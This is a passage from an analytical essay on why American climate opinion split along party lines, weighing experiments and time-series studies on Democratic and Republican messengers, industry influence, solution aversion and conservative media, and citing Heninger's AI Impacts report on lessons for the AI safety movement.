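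The results below are for strong Republicans. Merkley and Stecula rescaled scepticism from a seven-point scale to one running from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.06 equals 0.36 of a point on the original scale (0.06 × 6 steps).

| Cue that strong Republicans saw | Change in scepticism, 0 to 1 scale | Change on the seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats supportive | +0.06 | +0.36 |
| Republicans hostile | +0.06 | +0.36 |
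| Democrats supportive and Republicans hostile | +0.09 | +0.54 |
| Democrats and Republicans both supportive | About the same as the control group | About the same as the control group |

A shift of 0.36 is equivalent to about one strong Republican in three moving a single step while the rest stay put. That is small, but it followed a single cue, and a Democratic cue had as large an effect as a hostile cue from the participants' own party. Nicholson's experiments with Obama and McCain had found the same kind of reaction on other issues.

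The two cues together moved people by 0.09, less than the 0.12 sum of their separate effects, perhaps because the cues partly carry the same information. Research reviewed by Van Boven and Sherman suggests that Republicans who see Democrats backing climate science assume their own party must be against it. If so, a hostile Republican statement would only confirm what they had already guessed. The difference of 0.03 could also be due to chance.

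That explanation fits what happened when Republicans were supportive too. The Republican cue cancelled the effect of the Democratic one, as we would expect if it corrected a mistaken guess about where the party stood. But in this experiment, the consensus cue did not make strong Republicans any less sceptical than seeing no cue at all.

By 2019, most Americans, including those in the control group, had been through thirty years of climate politics and already knew which party worried about climate change. One more Democratic statement probably told participants little that was new, so the experiment may underestimate the effect that Democratic cues had when the issue was new. It may also overestimate the lasting effect of a cue, because participants answered soon after seeing it and nobody knows how many would have given the same answer a month later.

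The sample is another weakness. Mechanical Turk workers tend to be younger and more liberal than the country as a whole, and the Republicans among them may not be typical of Republican voters. Each condition had about 495 people, only a minority of them strong Republicans, so the estimates in the table are less precise than readers might expect from the total of 2,970.

### Two newspapers and about 54 quarters

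The time series has a different weakness. Its fourteen years of quarterly data provide only about 54 usable observations. Over the same period, the country went through two wars, a severe recession, a change of president and the rise of the Tea Party. With so few observations, a statistical model cannot reliably separate the influence of these events from that of politicians' messages.

Counting articles in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* is also an odd way to measure what Republicans heard. The usual defence, that other news organizations follow the big papers, may hold for which subjects they cover but is less convincing for how they cover them, particularly on Fox News, which is missing from the 2020 analysis. In 2006, 28% of Fox's climate stories referred explicitly to Gore's film, and a count of newspaper articles cannot show what Fox's presenters said about it.

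Research on a wider range of papers supports part of this picture. Sedona Chinn and colleagues analysed about 62,000 articles from 11 newspapers between 1985 and 2017 and found that politicians overtook scientists in the coverage during the 2000s, according to University of Michigan's *Polarization of climate change news is no hoax*. But climate coverage grew by 299% in elite outlets between 2011 and 2022 and by 144% in news sources in the American heartland, according to University of California San Diego research described in Clark's *Study reveals increasing polarization in climate change coverage*. Most of those years fall after Merkley and Stecula's data end, but the difference is a reason to doubt that two papers from New York and Washington represent what a Republican in Nebraska was reading.

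The environmentalist George Marshall, who has interviewed many professional climate deniers, raised a further objection in Breakthrough Institute's *Learning to Speak Across the Climate Divide*. He was responding to an essay in which Merkley and Stecula argued that deniers had appeared in no more than 25% of climate articles between 1984 and 2014. Marshall thinks a quarter is a lot. He also points out that counting articles treats all messages as equally persuasive, when a confident performer with a good story will persuade more people than a nervous scientist who qualifies every sentence. One denier told him that while environmentalists were writing reports nobody would read, his side was on conservative talk radio "day and night". A count of newspaper articles would miss those radio appearances.

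Marshall accepts that cues from politicians are a major influence on opinion, but he thinks Merkley and Stecula exaggerate that influence, because politicians and journalists also respond to their audiences. The Granger test only partly answers this objection. It suggests that Democrats were not reacting to Republican doubt, but a Republican senator may still have been reacting to it. Marshall agrees with Merkley and Stecula that environmentalists failed to engage people across the political spectrum, and admits that his own side had little interest in the concerns of people who did not already share its values.

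### Concern rose while the parties cooperated

An earlier study gives more weight to what Republican politicians did. Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins (2012), in *Shifting public opinion on climate change*, found that cues from politicians and the state of the economy had the largest effects on public concern between 2002 and 2010. The amount of media coverage also mattered, but those two things largely determined it.

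The researchers drew on 74 surveys with 84,086 respondents, according to an Ohio State University release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012). They judged politicians' positions from congressional press releases, votes and hearings, so their results do not depend on which politicians two newspapers chose to quote. Their index of concern corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat. It stayed between about 41 and 45 from 2002 to 2005, rose to about 53 by the third quarter of 2007, and had fallen below 45 by the end of 2008.

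During the climb, Democrats in Congress issued more statements in favour of climate action, Republicans voted against environmental measures less often, and McCain and other prominent Republican senators worked with Democrats on climate legislation. After 2007 Republicans voted against environmental measures steadily more often, and by 2010 their opposition was the highest ever recorded. Brulle and Jenkins (2012), in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*, add that Gore's film raised public concern strongly but briefly, and that concern fell once Republicans began to question the problem in 2007. Concern rose again in the spring of 2009, when House Democrats were campaigning for the cap-and-trade bill, and fell when Republicans and conservative groups attacked the Senate's version later that year.

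These figures are for the whole public, so a rise in concern among Democrats could hide a fall among Republicans, and the study does not rule out a backlash. It shows that national concern rose twice while Democrats were speaking out, and fell both times as Republican opposition grew. In the first period, some Republicans took the same side as Democrats, which is also the situation in which the Democratic cue did no harm in the 2019 experiment.

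### Television, radio and unemployment

In *The great divide*, Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster (2017) used 145 polls taken between 2001 and 2014 to build separate indexes of concern about climate change for Democrats and Republicans. They compared changes in each index with economic conditions and with changes in the number of climate stories on television, on radio and in newspapers. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations. A figure of +0.50 means that when coverage rose by one standard deviation, concern rose by half a standard deviation.

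| What increased | Change in Democrats' concern | Change in Republicans' concern |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* stories | +0.59 | No clear effect |
| Stories on ABC, CBS and NBC | No clear effect | +0.74 |
| Stories on PBS, the public broadcaster | +0.54 | −0.74 |
| CNN stories | No clear effect | +0.32 |
| Fox News stories | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Items on *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* | No clear effect | −0.36 |
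| Items on Rush Limbaugh's conservative radio show | +0.39 | −0.24 |
| Unemployment | No clear effect | −0.63 |

Some of these results look like backlash. Republican concern fell when PBS and two liberal comedy shows paid more attention to climate change, and Democratic concern rose when Limbaugh did. But Republican concern also fell when Limbaugh discussed it more, as we would expect if Republicans were listening to their own side. Republican concern rose with more coverage on CNN and the three big networks. Carmichael and colleagues suggest that Republicans saw these channels as less partisan and were more willing to reconsider their views when watching them.

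The figures for PBS and the networks may be unreliable. Equal and opposite effects for two similar kinds of broadcast often mean that the amounts of coverage rise and fall together, so the model cannot separate their effects. Carmichael and colleagues also counted stories without recording their content or which politicians appeared, so a PBS story is at best a rough substitute for a Democratic cue.

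Carmichael and colleagues found no clear link between Republican concern and the number of stories in the *New York Times*, one of the two papers on which Merkley and Stecula's backlash finding depends. The studies need not conflict. Merkley and Stecula found that coverage in general made Republicans slightly less sceptical, while the Democrats quoted in it made them more so, and a simple count of stories could easily miss these opposing effects. But because both studies analyse the same fifty-odd quarters, anything peculiar to that period would affect both, so neither provides an independent check on the other.

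Economic conditions explained more of the change in Republican concern than any group of media outlets did. A model with only unemployment, economic growth and war deaths accounted for 52% of the variation, while the media models accounted for at most 25%. Carmichael and colleagues had too few quarters of data to put the media and the economy into one model, so some of the apparent effect of news coverage may be due to the recession.

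### Conservatives who follow the news

*Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)* (Tesler, 2017) compares individuals, so its evidence does not depend on quarterly data. It looks at two subjects on which scientists agree and many conservatives do not. Conservatives who took in more political news were more doubtful about climate change, and news consumption was perhaps the strongest predictor of that doubt, but it had no influence on their views of evolution. The likely reason is that politicians argue about the climate all the time and seldom mention evolution. If conservatives doubted climate change mainly because they distrusted science in general, those who followed the news closely should have been no more doubtful than the rest.

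Tesler also looked at attentive conservatives in the 1990s, conservatives in other countries and a survey experiment. Conservative principles have been fairly constant across decades and borders, but what conservative politicians say about the climate has varied. If the principles alone made conservatives doubt global warming, conservatives in other decades and countries should doubt it too. Tesler concluded that American conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what political leaders say.

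This fits McCright and Dunlap's finding that Democrats and Republicans were further apart among college graduates. Guber grouped Gallup's respondents by how well they said they understood the issue, and found that people divided along party lines only as they learned about the issue and became familiar with the parties' positions.

This evidence supports the idea that opinion on climate change follows political leaders, but it does little to show which leaders. A conservative who watched the news every night heard both Gore and Republicans who disagreed with him. Tesler's results would look much the same if Republican voters had listened only to their own party. Of the studies described here, only Merkley and Stecula's experiment isolates the effect of the Democratic cue.

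### Donald Trump as a Republican messenger

Trump's career is a useful case for studying in-party cues because most Republican voters supported him and his dismissal of global warming was highly visible. *Elite cues and public climate attitudes* (*International Political Science Review*, published online December 2025) uses his presidency to examine whether like-minded leaders drive Republicans' climate scepticism. *Backlash or reinforcement?* examines whether his 2017 inauguration changed the link between party and climate beliefs or affected support for policies such as fracking and nuclear energy.

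*Emotional foundations of the public climate change divide* followed the same people through the 2016 election and found that belief in climate change fell generally right after the vote, while feelings toward the Republican Party grew warmer. If backlash were the usual response to a politician from the other side, Trump's victory should have made Democrats more convinced that the climate is changing. Grist describes a reaction of this kind, in which Trump jokes about global warming during a cold snap and his opponents scoff, perhaps holding their own view more firmly. But a general fall in belief is easier to explain if people were moving toward the winner than if half the country was reacting against him.

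However, the study covers a single election that every American lived through, so it had no unaffected group for comparison. The fall also came before Trump took office or changed any climate policy. People may have been responding to his victory, and to the sense that many other Americans agreed with him, more than to anything he had said about the climate.

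## Other explanations for the climate divide

Voters took much of their view of climate change from politicians, but that doesn't explain why Republican politicians turned against climate policy. Democratic advocacy is one possible reason. Researchers have proposed four others: a campaign by fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks, dislike of the proposed remedies, conservative media, and a general sorting of the parties that divided them on many issues at once. Each implies a different account of when the partisan gap should have opened, where it should be widest and whose views should have changed.

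| Explanation | When the gap should open | Where it should be widest | Who should move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic messengers | When Democrats become the best-known advocates | Where one party supplies most of the advocates | Republicans |
| Industry and think tanks | When companies start paying for doubt | Where fossil fuel companies are strong and politicians need private money | Republicans, if companies pick that party as their ally |
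| Dislike of the remedies | When costly regulation becomes a real prospect | Where the right is most hostile to regulation | People who favour free markets |
| Conservative media | When talk radio and Fox News reach large audiences | Where such media exist | Their listeners and viewers |
| General sorting | Gradually, in step with other issues | Wherever the parties are most hostile to each other | Both parties |

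The longest record of opinion comes from the General Social Survey, which asked Americans between 1974 and 2012 whether the country spent too little on the environment. Jeffrey Heninger reviews it in *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan*, which he wrote for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. In the late 1970s, Democrats were about 10 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say it did. Support then rose in both parties, faster among Republicans, and by 1990 more than 70% of each wanted more spending. Over the next twenty years, Democratic support stayed roughly level while Republican support fell steeply.

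Republicans seem to have turned against paying for environmental protection before they split from Democrats over the science, since the parties were still only 4 points apart in 1997 on whether warming had begun. That order fits the explanations based on cost and regulation. But support for government spending in general also fell in the early 1990s, so part of the Republican change may have had little to do with the environment.

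### Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks

Deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions would force oil and coal companies to change their business or lose much of it. In 1989, fossil fuel producers and manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition to lobby against climate policy. It spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it broke up in 2001. Brulle and Aronczyk (2019), in *Environmental Countermovements*, describe a broader opposition that also included trade associations, conservative think tanks and philanthropic foundations. This opposition tried both to influence upcoming votes and to change what people believed over many years.

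*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, is the best-known account of the scientists involved. A few prominent physicists had disputed the evidence on tobacco smoke, acid rain and the ozone layer before they turned to global warming. Several of them worked through the George C. Marshall Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Peter Jacques, Riley Dunlap and Mark Freeman (2008) examined 141 books that played down environmental problems and found that more than 92% of the books were linked to conservative think tanks.

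The sociologist Justin Farrell (2016) compared two decades of writing by 164 organizations that opposed climate science or policy. Those with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarizing texts and wrote about different themes than those without it. But donors may have chosen organizations that already wrote what they liked. Farrell studied what the organizations published and did not measure what voters came to believe.

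AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* dates the first sceptical climate publication from a major conservative think tank to 1991. For several years there were fewer than ten a year, mostly from the Marshall Institute, and they became common only in 1996 and 1997. These publications came early enough to explain the gap in belief that opened after 1997, but too late to explain the fall in Republican support for environmental spending that began around 1990.

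Think tanks had been attacking environmental rules for much longer. Scholars Strategy Network's *How Conservatives Have Undermined U.S. Environmental Policy* traces their campaign to the environmental laws of the 1970s, which alarmed businesses into funding the think tanks. Yet Republican voters became more favourable to environmental spending during the 1980s. Money and pamphlets were evidently not enough to turn these voters against it while Republican leaders were still signing environmental treaties.

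The gap also kept growing after some companies changed course. When the Global Climate Coalition broke up, some of its former members accepted climate science, though others kept promoting doubt. *High Hopes and Bitter Disappointment* (Guber, 2012) recounts that in 2007 the leaders of 150 companies, including Shell and General Electric, called for a binding legal framework on emissions. Republican belief in warming fell sharply over the next three years. By then the think tanks and politicians who doubted the science had their own audiences and donors, and could continue without the oil industry's full support.

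### Dislike of the remedies

People may also doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solutions. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay call this solution aversion. In their 2014 paper, *Solution Aversion*, they argue that it accounts for some of the Republican scepticism about environmental science.

In the main climate experiment described in Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), Democrats and Republicans read the same statement, that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century. They then read about a policy to deal with it, either regulation such as a carbon tax or a free-market measure such as innovation in green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no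 difference to Democrats' answers.

Liberals reacted in the same way on crime. When the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to play down how often such break-ins happen. *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (Bangor Daily News, 2014) describes another experiment, in which the Republicans most committed to free markets were especially ready to accept strong warnings about air pollution when the remedy suited their principles. Party loyalty cannot explain how they differed from the other participants, who were also Republicans.

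The size of the climate result is much less certain than its direction. The experiments each had between 120 and 188 participants, including people from both parties. If 60 Republicans took part, with 30 reading each policy, 22% would be about 7 people and 55% would be 16 or 17. The 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 23 points either way.

Later work suggests smaller effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026), which Campbell and Kay coauthored, tested ten messaging strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six strategies changed several attitudes, but only by 1 to 4 points, and they worked about equally well in both parties. Compared with these results, a change of 33 points in one party and none in the other would be extraordinary.

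Solution aversion fits the 1990s, when regulation became a concrete proposal, first as an energy tax and then as the Kyoto treaty. It fits the 1980s less well. Farber points out in *The Conservative as Environmentalist* that Barry Goldwater and William F. Buckley, two heroes of American conservatism, had publicly supported environmental protection. Ronald Reagan strongly opposed regulation in his first years as president but later championed the international agreement to protect the ozone layer. Conservatives of that period evidently did not see every environmental rule as a threat to their principles.

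Conservatives' leaders also influence what they see as a threat. A carbon tax that pays for cuts in other taxes needs few officials and leaves businesses to decide how to reduce emissions, so a conservative could easily defend it. Campbell and Kay nevertheless used a carbon tax as an example of a remedy Republicans dislike. Some of that dislike may come from hearing Republican politicians attack carbon taxes for thirty years. If so, solution aversion is partly a result of party cues.

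### Conservative media and the sorting of the parties

Rush Limbaugh's radio show went national in 1988 and Fox News began broadcasting in 1996, so both could spread doubt when the lasting gap in belief opened. Fox arrived too late to have started the fall in Republican support for environmental spending. Carmichael and colleagues found that Republican concern dropped when Limbaugh discussed the climate more, but that the number of Fox stories had no clear effect. Conservative media probably did more to carry Republican cues to voters and keep their attention on Gore than to create the division.

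General sorting is harder to dismiss, since Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many subjects since 1990. But sorting alone doesn't explain why the partisan gap is wider on the environment than on most other issues. In a 2023 Gallup survey of 24 issues, whether protecting the environment should come before developing energy tied with government health care for the widest partisan gap. When Pew Research Center asked about 21 priorities for the president and Congress that year, the environment and climate change had gaps of 47 and 46 points, about ten points wider than the next issue.

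Some other countries have strong party conflict without the American division over climate. In 2021 Pew Research Center asked people in 17 advanced economies whether they would change how they lived and worked to reduce the effects of climate change. Seven countries had no significant gap between left and right, and the American gap was almost twice as wide as any other. France and South Korea were among the seven, although people there report about as much party conflict as Americans do. Heninger found no correlation between the strength of party conflict and the size of the climate gap across the 14 countries with data on both.

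A comparison of only 14 countries could easily miss a moderate correlation, though. Willingness to change one's own life also differs from believing the science or supporting a tax. The comparison still rules out party hostility as the only cause of the divide over climate.

Sorting probably made the other causes more powerful. Arvai argues in *Why We Fight Over Climate Change* that politics became more like a team sport once the television networks began describing the country as red states and blue states. Oil companies could then concentrate their money on Republican states and swing states, where it would have the most effect. Republican voters are also more likely to live in places that depend on carbon-intensive industries, so a Republican politician who opposed emissions limits was often defending local jobs as well as pleasing donors.

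### Heninger's history of two alliances

Heninger put these causes together in *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?*, his 2024 report for AI Impacts, to learn how the AI safety movement could avoid becoming partisan too. He concludes that the division came from choices about whom to work with, and that different choices could have prevented it.

He argues that Republicans were still receptive when the climate became a political issue. The Senate unanimously ratified the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, in 1988, and Reagan called it "a monumental achievement". Reagan's administration helped create the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. When the first President Bush backed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, the Senate approved it without recording individual votes.

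Environmentalists and climate scientists had meanwhile formed an alliance with Democrats in Congress. Gore, who had studied under the climate scientist Roger Revelle, led hearings against Reagan's cuts to climate research. Environmental groups had paid little attention to warming until the late 1980s, when they saw that it could unite campaigns on forests, energy and air pollution. Senator Timothy Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, said that supporters of energy conservation should "ride the global warming issue", because conservation would be right even if the theory of warming was wrong. People who suspected that environmentalists had chosen the remedy before the problem could cite that remark. In 1992 the Sierra Club and other groups that had mostly stayed out of party politics endorsed Clinton and Gore.

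Heninger thinks two failed proposals then gave Republicans an easy target. The first, the 1993 energy tax, exempted solar and wind power but not nuclear or hydroelectric power, which also emit almost no carbon, and the administration later added exemptions for favoured industries. Supporters of the tax did badly in the 1994 elections, when Republicans won the House for the first time in 40 years, though a ban on assault rifles also lost Democrats votes. The second, the 1997 Kyoto treaty, set no limits for developing countries, although the Senate had voted unanimously against any such treaty months earlier.

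Fossil fuel companies, sceptical scientists and conservative think tanks began to form a rival alliance in about 1990. Industry had not strongly favoured Republicans before then, and until 1996 most conservative think tanks took no public position on climate change. Heninger believes environmentalists could have won some of them over during those years. After the Republicans took the House, Congress held fewer hearings on the subject and invited similar numbers of mainstream scientists and sceptics. Newspapers increasingly presented the science as evenly disputed until about 2003. Heninger admits he cannot tell whether the think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them.

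### What partisanship cost the environmental movement

A movement might accept division if the division brought attention and new laws. Heninger looked for evidence of both and found little. Gallup's overall results on four questions about global warming were roughly flat between 2001 and 2021. In published books, phrases such as "acid rain" and "endangered species" became rarer after the early 1990s. Use of "climate change" grew quickly before 1990, levelled off while the parties were dividing, and grew again from the mid-2000s, so partisanship did not stop attention from growing, even if it did not cause the growth.

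He measured legislation by counting major federal environmental laws and amendments since 1945. Congress passed far more of them from the 1960s to the 1980s than in the decades before or after. The Senate unanimously ratified four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but refused to ratify four others that the United States signed between 1989 and 2001. Obama negotiated the Paris climate agreement, Trump left it, Biden rejoined, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in 2025.

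The count does not prove that partisanship stopped the laws. Congress created the basic system for regulating air, water and waste in the 1970s, so it may have needed fewer new laws afterward, and the remaining problems were more expensive to solve. One-party support was also enough to pass the largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which received no Republican votes. But that support did not protect the law in 2025, when a Republican Congress ended or cut short many of its tax credits.

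Heninger compares AI safety to the climate movement of the 1980s, when most people had not yet chosen a side. He advises advocates to build relationships with congressional staff and think tanks in both parties, and to keep doing so even after a partisan gap begins to open. He also warns against badly drafted bills and against taking positions on unrelated disputes. The Sierra Club, for instance, now campaigns for abortion rights, although it may have adopted such causes after environmentalism had become partisan.

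### Was the division avoidable?

Critics of Heninger's report accept that the parties divided over climate change but not that environmentalists could have prevented the split. They point out that he gives little evidence that the movement neglected Republicans. Most of his examples concern Gore and Clinton, who were politicians with their own aims, and Gore's hearings in the 1980s did not divide the public at the time. They also object that he reaches his conclusion largely by eliminating other explanations, without working out what environmentalists should have done instead and what would have followed. A movement cannot simply produce a Republican as committed as Gore. They add that without Gore, perhaps neither party would have done anything serious about the climate.

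A former environmental lobbyist who worked in Washington from about 1990 to 2001 recalls regularly cooperating with the Heritage Foundation, the Cato Institute and other conservative groups, and winning some victories with them. This supports Heninger's belief that conservatives were open to persuasion, but contradicts his claim that environmentalists worked with only one side. By 2001, the lobbyist says, partners on both sides feared for their fundraising and access to politicians, and Republican activists were pressing lobbyists to stay loyal to the party. This is one person's memory, but it suggests that the alliances broke down under pressure even where environmentalists had built them.

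Heninger addressed some of these objections when discussing the report, but has not answered them all. His alternative United States would look like the country in the 1980s, or like France or South Korea today. He concedes that such comparisons cannot show what would have happened. He blames fossil fuel companies more than environmentalists for their choices, but concentrates on environmentalists because other movements can learn from what they controlled. He suggests that Gore could have made his film with a Republican such as McCain or Arnold Schwarzenegger, though the partisan gap was already wide by 2006.

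The critics themselves attribute the divide to a clash of interests. Fossil fuel companies and environmentalists were each powerful enough to win a party's support, and they were bound to conflict once Congress considered policies that would seriously reduce the companies' profits. The ozone treaty supports this view. It imposed binding international rules under a conservative president, but the chemical companies it affected could sell substitutes for the banned products, whereas oil companies have no comparable substitute for oil.

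A clash of interests makes opposition inevitable, but the opposition need not come from a single party. Democrats from energy-producing states helped to defeat the 1993 tax, and oil companies could have kept giving to both parties. Some countries with large fossil fuel industries do not have a partisan gap like the American one. Conflict over climate policy was probably unavoidable in the United States, and by the mid-1990s Republicans were the party more likely to side with industry. But a gap of more than 50 points over whether warming had begun was much less certain to develop.

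Most of the explanations can be true together. Companies paid think tanks to produce doubt, Republican politicians and broadcasters repeated it, and Republican voters took it as their party's position. Dislike of regulation made these voters more willing to believe it. Democratic messengers could have added to the effect by making their own party's position clear, which is how cues from Democrats worked in Merkley and Stecula's experiment. The explanations differ only in what they imply would have happened with different advocates. If industry was going to supply hostile messages from Republicans whatever environmentalists did, more Republican allies might have narrowed the partisan gap but could not have closed it.

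## Republican and joint messengers for climate action

In April 2008, Newt Gingrich and Nancy Pelosi sat together on a sofa in a television advertisement. They admitted they often disagreed, but Gingrich said the country had to act on climate change. Al Gore had asked him to take part, as Moorhead (2011) reported in *Attack ad says Newt Gingrich aligned with Dems on global warming*. The Alliance for Climate Protection, which Gore had founded, produced the advertisement for a campaign of "unlikely pairs". Republicans who distrusted Pelosi would see a Republican they knew taking the same position.

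Gingrich was a reasonable choice because in 2007 he had told an interviewer that he would "strongly support" mandatory limits on carbon emissions if they came with permit trading and tax incentives. *Gingrich On Climate Change* (Jackson, 2011) describes his quick retreat from that position. Conservatives complained about the advertisement, and on 22 April 2008 Gingrich told supporters that he did not think there was conclusive proof of global warming. Two weeks later he publicly opposed a Senate cap-and-trade bill. In 2009 he testified against the House Democrats' bill, though he said he would still consider a version covering only the 2,000 most polluting sites.

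Gingrich was slower to give up on the advertisement. Jackson reports that he soon expressed regret about it, but NewsBusters' *Newt Still Defends Global Warming Commercial with Pelosi* (2010) reports that he was still defending it in April 2010. The ad mainly hurt him when he ran for president. Asked about global warming, his rival Mitt Romney said he was not planning on "cutting an ad with Nancy Pelosi", and the crowd applauded, according to ABC News' *Romney Jabs Newt Over 2008 Global Warming Ad* (2011). Romney's campaign used the footage in a web video called "Newt and Nancy". Moorhead and PolitiFact found that outside groups supporting Romney and another candidate, Rick Perry, also attacked Gingrich over the ad.

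In December 2011 Gingrich called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years. He said Pelosi had become so "radioactive" that conservatives who saw him beside her never heard the message. His account supports the idea of backlash, but he was explaining himself to Republican primary voters and had a strong incentive to blame Pelosi. She had also become far more controversial among Republicans since 2008, so the pairing may have looked worse in hindsight. He was still tied for the lead in the Republican race while the attacks were running.

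### McCain, Inglis and the Climate Solutions Caucus

John McCain went further than Gingrich and sponsored legislation. He and Joe Lieberman, then a Democratic senator, wrote a cap-and-trade bill that the Senate rejected by 55 votes to 43 in October 2003, with six Republicans in favour. A second version, which included support for nuclear power, lost by 60 votes to 38 in 2005. The bills gave emissions limits a prominent Republican sponsor. McCain still won his party's presidential nomination in 2008, so support for climate policy evidently did not yet disqualify a Republican. After losing the election, he opposed the Democrats' cap-and-trade bill, and in 2010 he defeated a conservative challenger in his Senate primary.

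Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, is the usual example of the risk Republicans can take by speaking for climate action. He represented a strongly Republican district from 1993 to 1999 and again from 2005 to 2011. During his first period in Congress he dismissed climate change without looking into the science. "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it", he later said, and that was enough for him to oppose it. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, who interviewed Inglis and three other former members of Congress, quote this remark in *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (2018). It is the clearest first-hand account of backlash against Gore, though Inglis gave it after he had changed his mind and come to regret his earlier view.

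Inglis's family persuaded him to take climate change seriously. He voted against cap-and-trade in 2009 because he considered it a large tax increase that would expand government. He proposed instead to tax carbon dioxide and cut payroll taxes by the same amount. In the 2010 primary he lost heavily to a challenger with Tea Party support. Inglis says he had committed "various heresies", including one on climate change. He had also voted for the 2008 bank rescue and opposed the troop increase in Iraq, so his defeat does not show how many votes he lost over climate change alone.

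Inglis now runs republicEN, a group that makes the conservative case for climate action. Its favoured policy, a carbon tax that does not raise total revenue, has not become federal law. He told Van Boven and colleagues that Democrats often praise him because his defeat confirms their belief that conservatives are stupid. Such praise would do little to help him with a Republican audience.

The House Climate Solutions Caucus tried to spare Republicans from acting alone on climate. Carlos Curbelo, a Republican, and Ted Deutch, a Democrat, both from Florida, founded it in 2016. Members had to join in pairs, one from each party, so Democrats could not outnumber Republicans. It had grown to 90 members by 2018. The Citizens' Climate Lobby, a volunteer group that recruited for the caucus, was deliberately friendly. In one meeting, volunteers thanked a Republican congressman for his military service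 in Iraq before they mentioned the climate. He told them they were "not normal", because people like them did not usually say nice things about him, and he then joined the caucus.

The caucus had more influence over small questions than large ones. In July 2017, 46 House Republicans, including many caucus members, voted with Democrats to keep a study of climate threats in a defence bill. A year later, most of the caucus's Republicans voted for a resolution condemning carbon taxes. Curbelo opposed the resolution and introduced a carbon tax bill that month. In November 2018 he lost his seat to a Democrat in a district that Hillary Clinton had won easily in 2016. Several other Republican members of the caucus also lost their seats. These Republicans had often joined because their districts leaned Democratic, which also made them likely to lose in a bad year for their party.

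### What happens when Republicans speak

Experimental results are more encouraging. In 2019, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues at Yale tested online videos in two competitive congressional districts, one near St. Louis and one near Atlanta. They published the experiment in 2021, and The Journalist's Resource describes it. The speakers were Inglis, the retired Air Force general Ron Keys, the evangelical climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe, and Jerry Taylor, a Republican who ran a centrist think tank. Each spoke from personal experience. Keys, for example, talked about military bases at risk from rising seas.

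The researchers randomly chose which zip codes would receive the videos, and people there saw an average of about seven each over a month. An advertising firm aimed the videos at conservatives who were neither alarmed about climate change nor dismissive of it, according to Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021). The researchers surveyed 1,600 people beforehand and a different 1,600 afterwards, half of them from areas that had received the videos. The second survey included 540 Republicans.

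| Share of Republicans agreeing | No videos | Videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming is real | 33% | 40% | 7 points |
| Humans are causing it | 19% | 29% | 10 points |
| It will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | 16 points |

The share of Democrats who said that global warming is real was 6 points higher in the areas with videos, and the share who blamed humans for it was 9 points higher, so Democrats did not react against the conservative speakers.

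These are large effects for online advertising, but they are imprecise. If about half of the 540 Republicans lived in areas with videos, chance could produce differences of roughly 8 points in either direction, and more if people in the same zip code tend to think alike. The 7-point difference is therefore weak evidence on its own, while the 16-point difference is much harder to explain by chance. The experiment shows that a campaign with conservative speakers can work. However, no group heard the same arguments from Democrats, so we can't tell how much of the campaign's success was due to the speakers.

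In *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, Benegal and Scruggs (2018) compared the effects of different speakers. All 1,341 participants read a statement denying climate change, then a correction explaining that scientists broadly agree that the climate is changing and that humans are responsible. The researchers randomly attributed the correction to Republicans, Democrats or nonpartisan climate scientists. According to UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, corrections attributed to Republicans worked best regardless of the participant's party, and corrective information narrowed the gap between the parties.

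Benegal and Scruggs think that Republicans were persuasive because people do not expect them to defend climate science and know that doing so may hurt them politically. In a newspaper article about their research, *Pruitt's EPA denies climate science. Republicans can correct him. Will they* (2018), they cite Inglis's defeat as an example of this harm. Their explanation fits Afrouzi and colleagues' model, in which a speaker has most influence when listeners are surprised and also trust the speaker. It also means that part of the advantage depends on few Republicans speaking out. If a hundred Republican members of Congress defended climate science, each would be less surprising, although together they would show Republican voters that the party had changed its position.

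### The same policy from either party

People who accept that the climate is changing may still oppose a policy that would raise energy prices. In 2014, Van Boven and colleagues tested support for two climate policies with a national panel of 1,056 people, including 458 Democrats and 433 Republicans. Participants read about either a cap-and-trade system or a carbon tax offset by cuts in other taxes. Half read that House Democrats had proposed the policy and House Republicans opposed it, and half read the reverse. All participants rated their support from −3 to +3.

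| Who proposed the policy | Democrats' support | Republicans' support | Difference between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, with Republicans opposed | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 |
| Republicans, with Democrats opposed | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

Changing the sponsor nearly removed the difference between the parties but had much less effect on total support, because support fell among Democrats as it rose among Republicans. In a population with equal numbers of each, average support would rise only from 0.69 to 0.76. A Republican sponsor would therefore be more useful to advocates who want to avoid a partisan division than to those who want as many supporters as possible.

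The type of policy mattered less than its sponsor. People slightly preferred the carbon tax, but Republicans did not prefer it more than Democrats did, even though conservatives had designed it to suit conservative principles. This fits poorly with the theory of solution aversion, which predicts that a market-friendly remedy will appeal especially to Republicans.

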